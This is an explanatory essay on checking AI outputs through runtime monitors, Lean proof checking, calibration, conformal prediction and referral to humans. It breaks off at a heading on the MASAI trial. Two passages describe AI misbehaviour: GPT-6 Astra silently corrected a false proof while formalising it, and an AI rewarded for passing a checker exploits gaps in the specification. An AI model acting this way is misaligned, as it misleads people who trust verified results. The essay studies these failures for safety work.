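Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. The check is just as good whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an unreliable AI. Engineers who can't prove a learned component correct can therefore pass every output through a much simpler component that accepts or rejects it, and prove only the simpler component correct.

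To check outputs, engineers first need a specification that a program can test. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, which is an inequality on their positions. "The image contains no pedestrian" would not qualify. The check must also finish before a bad output does harm, which means within a fiftieth of a second for a controller like the X8's. Finally, the system needs a safe alternative to any output the checker rejects, because an aircraft still needs a command, whereas a developer can discard rejected software and try again.

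### One control cycle

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance when they apply it to moving machines. A common form is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe, a simple backup controller that has been, and a runtime monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and more recently applied it to deep learning.

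Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall, and the backup simply brakes as hard as it can. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. Sensors measure the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. The learned controller proposes a command, such as gentle acceleration.
3. The monitor calculates the car's position and speed at the next cycle if it follows that command.
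4. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still stop the car from there.
5. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The fourth step is necessary because a crash can become unavoidable before the car hits anything, just as the drone can be climbing too fast to stop below its ceiling.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), brakes that slow the car by 8 m/s² stop it in

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

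The monitor has to step in well before that. If the proposed command is to accelerate at 3 m/s² and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car could accelerate for 0.4 seconds, which is one cycle plus the delay. In that time it would cover 8.2 metres and reach 21.2 m/s, and braking from that speed would take another 28.1 metres. The monitor must therefore reject the command if the wall is less than about 36 metres away, and that threshold must be larger if the sensor might overstate the distance.

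The safety proof is short. If the backup can stop the car now, and the monitor only lets through commands that leave the backup able to stop it, then the backup can always stop it. This proof doesn't depend on the learned controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can change the controller without repeating the proof. By contrast, each software update weakens a fleet's driving record as evidence of safety.

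However, the proof depends on how well the brakes work. If the road is wet and they slow the car at only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at the last permitted moment hits the wall at 54 km/h, even though the monitor worked as designed.

### Flight experience

The US Air Force has had a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16s since autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate it had been falling, it would have covered that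 distance in about three seconds.

This case shows that a monitor can work without any information about why the main controller is failing, and that a human supervisor can do little in a few seconds. But the main controller here was a human pilot, not an AI, and a single rescue can't show how often the system would fail.

Engineers have tested similar arrangements with automated controllers. The X-62A's older safety system served as the check when machine-learning software flew the aircraft. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of uncrewed aircraft intended for cities. The safety software runs independently of the autopilot, assesses risk during the flight and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

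Aviation also has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, whose 2017 edition covers uncrewed aircraft with "complex functions". In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace treats learned components as one such function. He says the goal is for the FAA to accept the monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified. Ordinary aviation software has to meet its requirements and do nothing else. Nobody can show this for a neural network, so the monitor has to keep any unintended behaviour from affecting safety.

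### How reliable the monitor must be

Suppose the AI commands something unsafe once in 1,000 hours, and the target is aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If the monitor misses a fraction *q* of the unsafe commands, then

(1/1,000) × *q* ≤ 1/1,000,000,000

so it may miss only one in a million. A worse AI needs an even better monitor. If it commanded something unsafe every hour, the monitor could miss only one in a billion. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

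Testing alone can hardly show that a monitor is this good. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to see it catch 3 million unsafe commands in a row. The AI would take 3 billion hours to produce that many, so the testers would have to invent most of them. Making the monitor simple enough to prove correct is more practical.

But a proof of the monitor's logic does not cover its inputs. Suppose the monitor relies on the same camera as the AI, and low sun blinds that camera in one of every 100 cases where the AI commands something unsafe. The monitor will miss those cases however good its logic is. That means an accident every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. The real share may be higher than one in 100, because the glare that blinds the monitor is also a likely reason for the AI's mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components are prone to such shared faults,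 and that using different algorithms or types of sensor makes them less common.

A second learned model is a doubtful monitor for similar reasons. The National Academies committee explained that networks learn only the features that their training task requires. A novelty detector can therefore miss an unfamiliar object that differs from the training examples in some other way. *Science of Safe AI* adds that the right answers are not available while the system is running. A monitor can compare the AI's estimate of a position with another estimate, but not with the true position.

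The backup must be just as reliable as the monitor. If it failed once in every 10,000 times it was needed, there would still be one accident in 10 million hours, even with a perfect monitor. False alarms also matter if switching is risky. Suppose the monitor takes over needlessly once in 100 hours, and one in a million of these interventions causes an accident. False alarms alone would then cause one accident in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate.

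### Monitors with different sensors

Cofer's team addressed several of these problems in a system for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three monitors made their own estimates: one from GPS, one from measured accelerations, and one by finding the painted line with conventional image processing. The system used the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence, and could command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the decision-making software from a formal specification, with a proof that the software was correct.

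The team deliberately trained the network badly to provoke errors. In one run, the network had been trained only on morning images but had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation shows that the design can work, but it gives no failure rates, so it does not show that the design misses fewer than one error in a million. The monitors were also not fully independent. The one that used accelerations took its starting position from GPS or the image processing, so an error in either could carry over to that monitor.

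Cofer himself asked whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup simpler than the network. They probably can for an aircraft on a runway, because the monitor only has to check that the aircraft isn't about to leave the runway, and GPS measures position well. Nobody has an equally simple device for recognising pedestrians. A radar or laser scanner can detect an obstacle, which is enough for a car that stops for every obstacle, but it cannot distinguish a post from a person about to step off the kerb.

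### What the backup allows

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the learned controller in a Simplex system can operate only within the region from which someone has proved that the backup can recover. The proof may cover only a small part of the region from which the backup can actually recover, as in the pendulum experiments. A monitor built on such a proof would often override the learned controller when there was no danger.

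One remedy is to have several backups. Jäger and colleagues do this for mobile robots that follow a path. Their system calculates each backup's safe region for the current conditions and switches between backups during recovery. It kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults.

Engineers can also check the backup while the system is running instead of proving it safe beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can be safe. Engineers can then use controllers that work well but are hard to verify, including neural networks. In one case study, a group of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

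Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, so a single false alarm permanently leaves the machine with its slower or clumsier backup. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, developed a method for returning control and for retraining the network after it proposes something unsafe. They tested it on a ground rover and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. The rover can operate without its neural controller for a while, but a patient may receive the backup's cruder insulin doses for hours.

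### Proofs that a small program can check

When an AI writes software or mathematics, the developer can check the output before anyone relies on it. The developer therefore doesn't need a backup controller and can wait hours for the answer.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A proof in Lean breaks the argument into steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

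Programmers can use the same method for software by writing the specification as a mathematical statement. For a sorting program, the specification could be that for every input list, the output contains exactly the same items in ascending order. An AI can then write both the program and a proof that the program meets this specification.

The AI doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. Suppose only one in 100 of its attempted proofs is valid, and it makes 10,000 attempts. The kernel accepts the 100 valid proofs and rejects the other 9,900. A human reviewer who wrongly approved one bad proof in 100 would let through 99 bad ones, so about half of the approved proofs would be wrong. With the kernel, a low success rate uses more computing time but doesn't make an accepted proof any less valid. The developer still has to trust the kernel, but it is much easier to inspect than the AI because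 it is small and stays the same for every proof.

The Lean project's public leaderboard for AI systems follows this division of labour. People carefully review each new problem before adding it, but a program checks the solutions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A large release of AI-written mathematics shows what difference the kernel makes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards.

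Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. If each family has one main result and answers one problem, the model produced results for about 9% of the problems and machine-checked proofs for about 4%. These were research questions, many of them open, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an AI could prove an ordinary program correct.

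The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

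Human review is slow by comparison. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems sensible, since experts could then have started with the results least likely to waste their time.

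### When the specification is wrong

Hobbs and colleagues separate two questions, "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" A machine-checked proof addresses only the first. If the specification for the sorting program required the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a useless program that always returned an empty list could still be proved correct.

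A specification can also describe a simpler computer than the real one. To search a sorted list, a program often adds the first and last positions and halves the sum to find the middle. This works for whole numbers of any size, but many programs store positions as signed 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the search has narrowed to positions between 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum is too large and typically wraps round to a negative number. The program then looks for an item at position −597,483,648 and probably crashes. A proof that assumes whole numbers can be any size would not reveal this error.

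The Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September is a real example of a formal statement that differs from the written one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI claimed to have proved that their solutions can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. One estimate in the paper limits the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. In Lean, a second estimate includes an extra quantity and has a different proof.

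The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who used the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives because "Lean has checked the paper" would be relying on an estimate Lean never checked. Similarly, a certificate that a valve closes within five seconds doesn't help an engineer whose design needs it to close within four.

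Bastounis and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only the original argument and was told that Lean had accepted it would have believed a false proof.

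Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This result concerns the general problem, so it doesn't show how often an AI will mistranslate a typical requirement. The more immediate danger is that developers reward the AI for getting past the checker. An AI that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find any gap in the specification, because a gap usually makes the statement easier to prove.

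The best defence against a faulty specification is to read it closely, which is practical because it is usually much shorter than the program and proof that go with it. People can also test it, for example by writing a few obviously wrong programs and checking that none of them meets the specification. The empty-list program would have exposed the gap in the sorting specification. Such tests catch only the mistakes that someone thinks to try, so the wrong programs should not come from the person or AI that wrote the specification.

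## Calibrated uncertainty and prediction sets

No simple program can confirm that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung in the way a checker can confirm that a proof is valid or that two aircraft are 30 metres apart. A classifier can still attach a probability to its answer, and a doctor can use that probability if the model is well calibrated. Testers can measure calibration on past cases. They can also turn the probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

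### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers group a model's predictions by stated confidence and work out how many in each group are right. Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 X-rays:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 72% | 2 points |
| 90% | 6,800 | 89% | 1 point |
| 99% | 200 | 60% | 39 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

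ECE = 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.39 ≈ 0.021

This model's confidence differs from its accuracy by two percentage points on average, but when its confidence is about 99%, it is wrong 40% of the time instead of 1%. A busy doctor is least likely to check these answers, and there are too few of them to affect the average much.

A model can also be overconfident on some images in a group even when its average accuracy matches its confidence. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to a group of images. 80% of them come from fixed scanners, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 20% come from portable machines, where it is right 70% of the time. The model is right on exactly 90% of the whole group, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is zero, although it is overconfident by 20 points on the portable images. Testers will notice this only if they measure accuracy separately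 for each kind of machine.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful either. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that even a predictor that ignores its input can be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score helps distinguish such predictors from more informative ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If half of all patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone 50% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that correctly gives half the patients a 90% probability and the other half 10% also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is better, at 0.09.

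Developers can often correct poor calibration after training. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, developers can relabel them as 75%. This usually doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't help a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) makes this point about models that decline to answer when their confidence is low.

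### A test that cautious forecasts can pass

ECE is a score, so someone still has to decide how low it must be. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, instead proposes pass-or-fail tests for forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's temperature or a robot's position. Each forecast comes with intervals. If the forecasts are calibrated, half of the outcomes fall inside the 50% intervals, nine-tenths inside the 90% intervals, and so on for every level.

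Intervals that are too narrow are dangerous, because a robot near a cliff may drive closer to the edge than it should. Intervals that are too wide only make it overcautious. Valentin's safety test is therefore one-sided. It finds the level at which the intervals contain the fewest outcomes relative to their stated percentage, and the forecaster fails if that shortfall is larger than

√(ln(1/α) / 2N) + tolerance

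N is the number of forecasts, and α is the chance that a calibrated forecaster fails the test. The tolerance is a small error that the engineers accept. Without it, almost any forecaster would fail a test with enough data, since none is perfect.

Valentin applied the test to a year of daily temperature forecasts. With 365 forecasts and α at 5%, the first term is 6.4 percentage points, and he allowed 2 more as tolerance. The forecaster passed this test but failed a two-sided test that detects any departure from calibration, because the midpoints of its forecasts had a small systematic error. On a third test, which checked 18 levels separately, it failed with no tolerance and passed with a tolerance of 2 points. Engineers should therefore choose the test before they see the results.

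The one-sided test mostly doesn't detect systematic errors like this one, which Valentin considers appropriate if safety depends only on honest intervals. An otherwise perfect forecaster that ran 1.6°C too warm every day would probably pass, because the share of outcomes inside its intervals would be at most about 6 percentage points too low. That bias may not matter for the weather, but a robot that always overestimates its distance from a cliff could go over the edge even if its intervals are nearly wide enough.

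Passing the test is also limited evidence of calibration. Forecasters are assumed to be calibrated and fail only if there is strong evidence that they are not, so a small sample makes passing easier. With 100 forecasts and a tolerance of 2 points, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contained only 76% of outcomes could pass.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reverses the burden of proof for software that assesses from surgical video whether the surgeon has a clear enough view to cut safely. The method starts from the assumption that the rate of false confirmations is above the limit, and certifies the software only if the data make that implausible. With a limit of 10% and 95% confidence, certification requires at least 29 unclear videos with no false confirmations, or 46 with one. The software must pass in every group of videos, including those from each equipment vendor and country, so a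 group with too few videos blocks certification. This seems the better default for a safety-critical function.

Valentin's tests can also be run separately on groups of forecasts with similar reported uncertainty. A forecaster can pass an overall test despite being overconfident when its reported uncertainty is low and too cautious when it is high, because the two errors cancel. He calls this pattern the worst failure for safety, since the forecasts are unreliable where they look most certain.

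Engineers can run a similar test during operation. Suppose they want an alarm if a system's 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes. The monitor keeps a running number that starts at 1. It multiplies this number by 0.8/0.9 each time an outcome falls inside its interval and by 0.2/0.1 each time one falls outside, so five misses in a row at the start would raise it to 32. If the alarm goes off at 20, a calibrated system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of triggering it, however long the monitor runs.

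Valentin tried such a monitor on a simulated robot whose software did not account for a steady drift. Over 20 runs of 500 steps at each drift level, the monitor raised an alarm in no runs with half the standard drift, 3 with the standard drift, and 9 with double the drift. It raised alarms more often as the drift grew, but still missed more than half of the runs with double the drift.

### How conformal prediction works

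Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, starts from the error rate that the user will accept and builds prediction sets to match. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a 10% error rate:

1. Collect 99 labelled cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
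3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and include each one that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and the model gives a photo of a skin lesion a 55% chance of being an ordinary mole, 35% of being melanoma and 10% of being something else. The scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, so the prediction set contains "ordinary mole" and "melanoma".

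The prediction set will contain the true answer with at least 90% probability if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, which is true when they are all drawn at random from the same population.

The reason is that, if the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new case scored with its true answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, its score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, so the set includes the true answer. Ties can only raise the probability that the true answer is included.

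The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. A poor model gives high scores to true answers, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. A hospital that happens to draw 99 easy cases would get a threshold that is too low. With 99 cases, a particular hospital's rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

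Very low error rates require very large calibration samples. If a user with 99 cases allows only one error in 1,000, the position in step 3 is 99.9, which rounds up to 100. There is no 100th score, so the method has to include every possible answer. Aviation's rate of one in a billion would require 999,999,999 calibration cases, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the limits of testing.

Even at modest rates, prediction sets may not be useful. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) considers a test with two possible answers and a 90% target. A model could meet the target by giving a single correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10%, and a single wrong answer for 10%. It could also give both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest, so that every definite answer was wrong. The guarantee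 applies to all the sets together, not separately to those with a single answer, which a doctor is most likely to act on. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with lists drawn up by several experts and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### Why 90% overall can mean 33% for some patients

Suppose 95% of patients have common conditions and 5% have rare ones. If the sets contain the right answer for 93% of the common cases and 33% of the rare ones, the overall rate is

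0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33% = 90%

The guarantee holds, although the sets miss two-thirds of the rare cases. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. The sets met the overall target only because, for ordinary moles, they contained the right answer more often than required. For the other six types, including melanoma, they contained it less often than required.

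A patient would prefer a 90% guarantee for people exactly like them, but no useful method can provide this for every possible population. Suppose a patient has a unique medical record, and a second population is identical to theirs except that everyone with that exact record has melanoma. If such people are rare enough, calibration samples from the two populations will look the same, so the method will treat the patient the same way in both. To meet the guarantee in the second population, it would have to include melanoma in the patient's set at least 90% of the time. The same goes for every other diagnosis, so the patient's set would contain, on average, at least 90% of all possible diagnoses. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published results of this kind in 2021.

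Developers can avoid this result by assuming more, for instance that patients with similar records have similar risks. The guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

A more practical remedy is to calibrate each group separately, though the guarantee within each group is still only an average. In the example, the rare cases would get their own threshold, which would raise their rate from 33% to 90% but make the sets larger. The groups can depend on the patient's characteristics or on the answer itself, with one threshold for melanoma and another for moles. Developers have to choose the groups without looking at the calibration results. Each group needs at least nine cases for a 90% target and far more for a reliable threshold. Mehrtens and colleagues note that collecting enough cases for every combination of sex, skin colour and disease can be impractical, and that developers with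 that much data might do better to use it for training.

### Moving to another hospital

Exchangeability often fails when a model is used in a new place. In the example, if the share of rare cases rises from 5% to 20%, the overall rate drops from 90% to 81%, even if the model does as well as before on each kind of case. The rate drops further if new equipment makes the model less accurate.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 hospitals. Its models use the first day's records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The researchers trained the models at some hospitals, calibrated them at others and tested them at a third group, and repeated this for ten different divisions of the hospitals.

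The overall rate was close to the 90% target. For one type of model, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right about 89% of the time.

The overall rate also did not reflect how severe this failure was. When the researchers multiplied the model's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, the rate for patients who died rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2.4%. Neither change affected the ranking of patients by risk, and the overall rate changed by no more than 0.2 points. Calibrating separately by outcome and level of risk raised the rate for deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then listed both survival and death for 63.7% of patients, so they were uninformative for those patients.

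You and colleagues tried calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as a laboratory result, because hospitals differ in what they record. When patients from all the test hospitals were pooled, this brought the worse-off group 0.3 to 1.9 points closer to the target, depending on the model. At individual hospitals, the gain was less than half a point, and one model did slightly worse, though that may be chance. In pooled results, a rate that is too low at one hospital can cancel out one that is too high at another. A hospital thinking of buying such a system should therefore ask for results from each test hospital.

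In other studies, even the overall rate fell. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several models on eye scans from new sites, and at one site the rate for one model was only 75.4%. A doctor could not have seen this from the output, because the model still gave a single answer for 94.8% of the scans. After the researchers recalibrated it on 10% of the scans from that site, the rate rose to about 95%, but only 20.7% of the scans still got a single answer. Recalibration showed that the model had been much less useful at that site than it seemed.

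*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme case. Eniolade trained five models to detect kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in India, then tested them on 97 patients from Boston. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from at most 0.02 to around 0.7, and the prediction sets contained the right answer for 21% to 25% of patients instead of 90%. One model gave a single answer for every patient and was right for 24% of them. Eniolade calls this a stress test, and it is weak evidence about normal use because seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data and he filled them in with typical values from India.

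Conformal prediction can still flag most of a model's errors when new data differ from the training data. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a statistical test confirmed such a difference in new samples from lymphoma patients. The original model misclassified 129 of the 789 samples, but conformal prediction flagged 112 of those errors as uncertain.

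Developers can try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This should work when the mix of patients is the only thing that has changed and developers can estimate how. It did not work in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, where prediction sets for pancreatic cancer samples contained the right answer only about 85% of the time, against a target of 95%, with or without the correction. Recalibrating on local cases is more dependable. Using 1,000 images from a new dataset, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reached 90.2% coverage against a target of 90%. But someone has to label those local cases, and label new ones whenever the equipment or the patients change.

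### Predicting whether a vehicle will stay safe

The same methods can give advance warning of danger. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied vehicles that a neural network steers using only camera images. A second model uses the latest images and steering commands to predict the probability that the vehicle will be safe a set number of steps later. Unlike a stability proof, this method does not require equations for the vehicle's motion.

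The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that had to stay in the right-hand lane. Some of their predictors predict safety directly from the images. Others first forecast what the camera will see, then assess whether the forecast scene is safe. The second kind was generally better at predicting far ahead.

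Simple safe-or-unsafe predictions were too unreliable for a controller to use. For the racing car, the predictors labeled 17% to 29% of unsafe situations safe when predicting 60 steps ahead, and 34% to 54% when predicting 180 steps ahead. Mao and colleagues therefore argue for calibrated probabilities. Recalibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one simple predictor from 0.07 to 0.008 for the racing car at 60 steps, and from 0.28 to 0.07 for the physical car at 90 steps. A few other predictors for the physical car still had an ECE of about 0.2 after recalibration.

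Mao and colleagues then used conformal prediction to put a margin around each probability. They sorted the predictions into equal-sized groups by stated probability. From each group they drew many random samples and measured the difference between the average prediction and the share of cases that turned out safe. They set the margin so that 95% of these differences fell within it. For the racing car, the margin averaged 9 percentage points, which would turn a prediction of 80% into a range from 71% to 89%. On test data, between 96% and 98.5% of the groups' errors fell within the margins, depending on the vehicle.

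These margins apply to the average of a group, not to a single prediction. If a predictor gives a group of situations an 80% chance of staying safe, half of them could be certain to stay safe while the other half have only a 60% chance. The prediction would be right on average, but a car in the second half would have a 40% risk of becoming unsafe, twice the predicted 20%.

The error rate was much higher on unfamiliar images. The part of the system that judges whether a scene is safe wrongly passed 0.42% of unsafe scenes on normal racing-car images, but 52.78% on forecast images with strong distortions. Adjusting the network during use reduced this to 7.07%. The method makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the network towards giving the same confident answer for all of them. This needs no labels, but it doesn't check whether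 that answer is right. It helped much less with the pole on the cart, where the rate only fell from 21.5% to 16.7%.

The distorted images came from the system's own forecasts, so the experiment does not show what would happen on a new track or in fog. Mao and colleagues expect the margins to widen when the vehicle meets a situation unlike its training data. However, they calculate the margin for each group of predictions in advance, so a predicted 95% chance of safety gets the same margin in an unfamiliar scene as in a familiar one.

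## Declining to answer and referring the case

A model that can estimate its chance of being wrong on a particular case can decline the cases where that chance is above a threshold and refer them to a person. Someone has to set that threshold first.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and a referral costs 2, in whatever units the hospital uses, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's chance of error on a case is *p*, answering costs 100*p* on average, while referring always costs 2. Answering is cheaper when

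100*p* < 2, or *p* < 2%

In general, the model should answer only if its chance of error is below the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1957 for machines that read printed characters.

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. Suppose the model puts its chance of error at 1% for each of 1,000 X-rays, but the true figure is 5%. It answers all of them and makes 50 errors instead of 10. The loss from those errors is 5,000, whereas referring every X-ray would have lost 2,000. If the model instead states 5% when the true figure is 1%, it refers each case at a loss of 2, when answering would have lost 1 on average. An unnecessary referral never wastes more than 2, but an overconfident answer can lose up to 98 more than a referral would have. A miscalibrated probability does no damage if it falls on the same side of the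 threshold as the true probability.

Some errors are usually more harmful than others. Suppose a missed disease has a penalty of 100, a false alarm has a penalty of 5, and a referral has a penalty of 2. The model may then answer "healthy" when the chance of disease is below 2% and "diseased" when it is above 60%, and it should refer every case in between.

### How many cases to answer

People may not agree on the costs, so developers often plot a curve instead. They sort the test cases from most to least confident, then work out, for each possible cut-off, what share of cases the model would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 test X-rays wrong:

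| Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Cost of errors and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 90% | 160 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 70% | 40 | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.2% | 11,000 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 20,000 |

The last column uses the same costs as before, and answering 70% has the lowest cost of these options. A hospital that only wanted an error rate below 2% might choose 90%, where the rate is 1.8%. But the 2,000 images between those two cut-offs contain 120 of the errors, a rate of 6%. Answering them costs 12,000, while referring them would cost 4,000. Chow's rule applies to each case, and a low average error rate can hide a group of cases that the model should have referred.

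The error rate falls along this curve only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

A developer can also turn a point on the curve into a statistical guarantee. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published a method of this kind for neural networks in 2017. In the simplest version, the developer fixes the cut-off, then tests the model on new images. If the model makes 40 errors in 7,000 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate on the images it answers is below about 0.75%, as long as future images resemble the tested ones.

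### When the person is also wrong

So far, the calculation has assumed that a person always gets a referred case right. If the person is wrong with probability *h*, a referral costs 2 + 100*h*, and the model should answer when

*p* < *h* + 2%

This can reverse the decision. Suppose a model and a radiologist have these error rates on two kinds of image:

| | Model wrong | Radiologist wrong | Cost if the model answers | Cost of referring |
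|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist fractures | 4% | 1% | 4 | 3 |
| Small lung nodules | 8% | 15% | 8 | 17 |

A model that referred the cases it was least sure about would send the nodules to the radiologist and keep the fractures, even though the radiologist would help more with the fractures. In learned deferral, developers train the system to predict the person's errors as well as its own, and to refer a case only when the person is likely to do enough better to justify the referral. David Madras and colleagues described this approach in 2018 as "learning to defer".

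This approach needs data that hospitals rarely collect. For each training case, the developer must have the radiologist's unaided answer and the truth from another source, such as a biopsy. If the developer uses the radiologist's own report as the truth, the radiologist will seem never to make mistakes, and the system will refer too many cases. Estimates of a radiologist's accuracy also describe a particular person under particular conditions. A new radiologist, or the same radiologist at four in the morning, may have different weaknesses.

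### The MASAI trial

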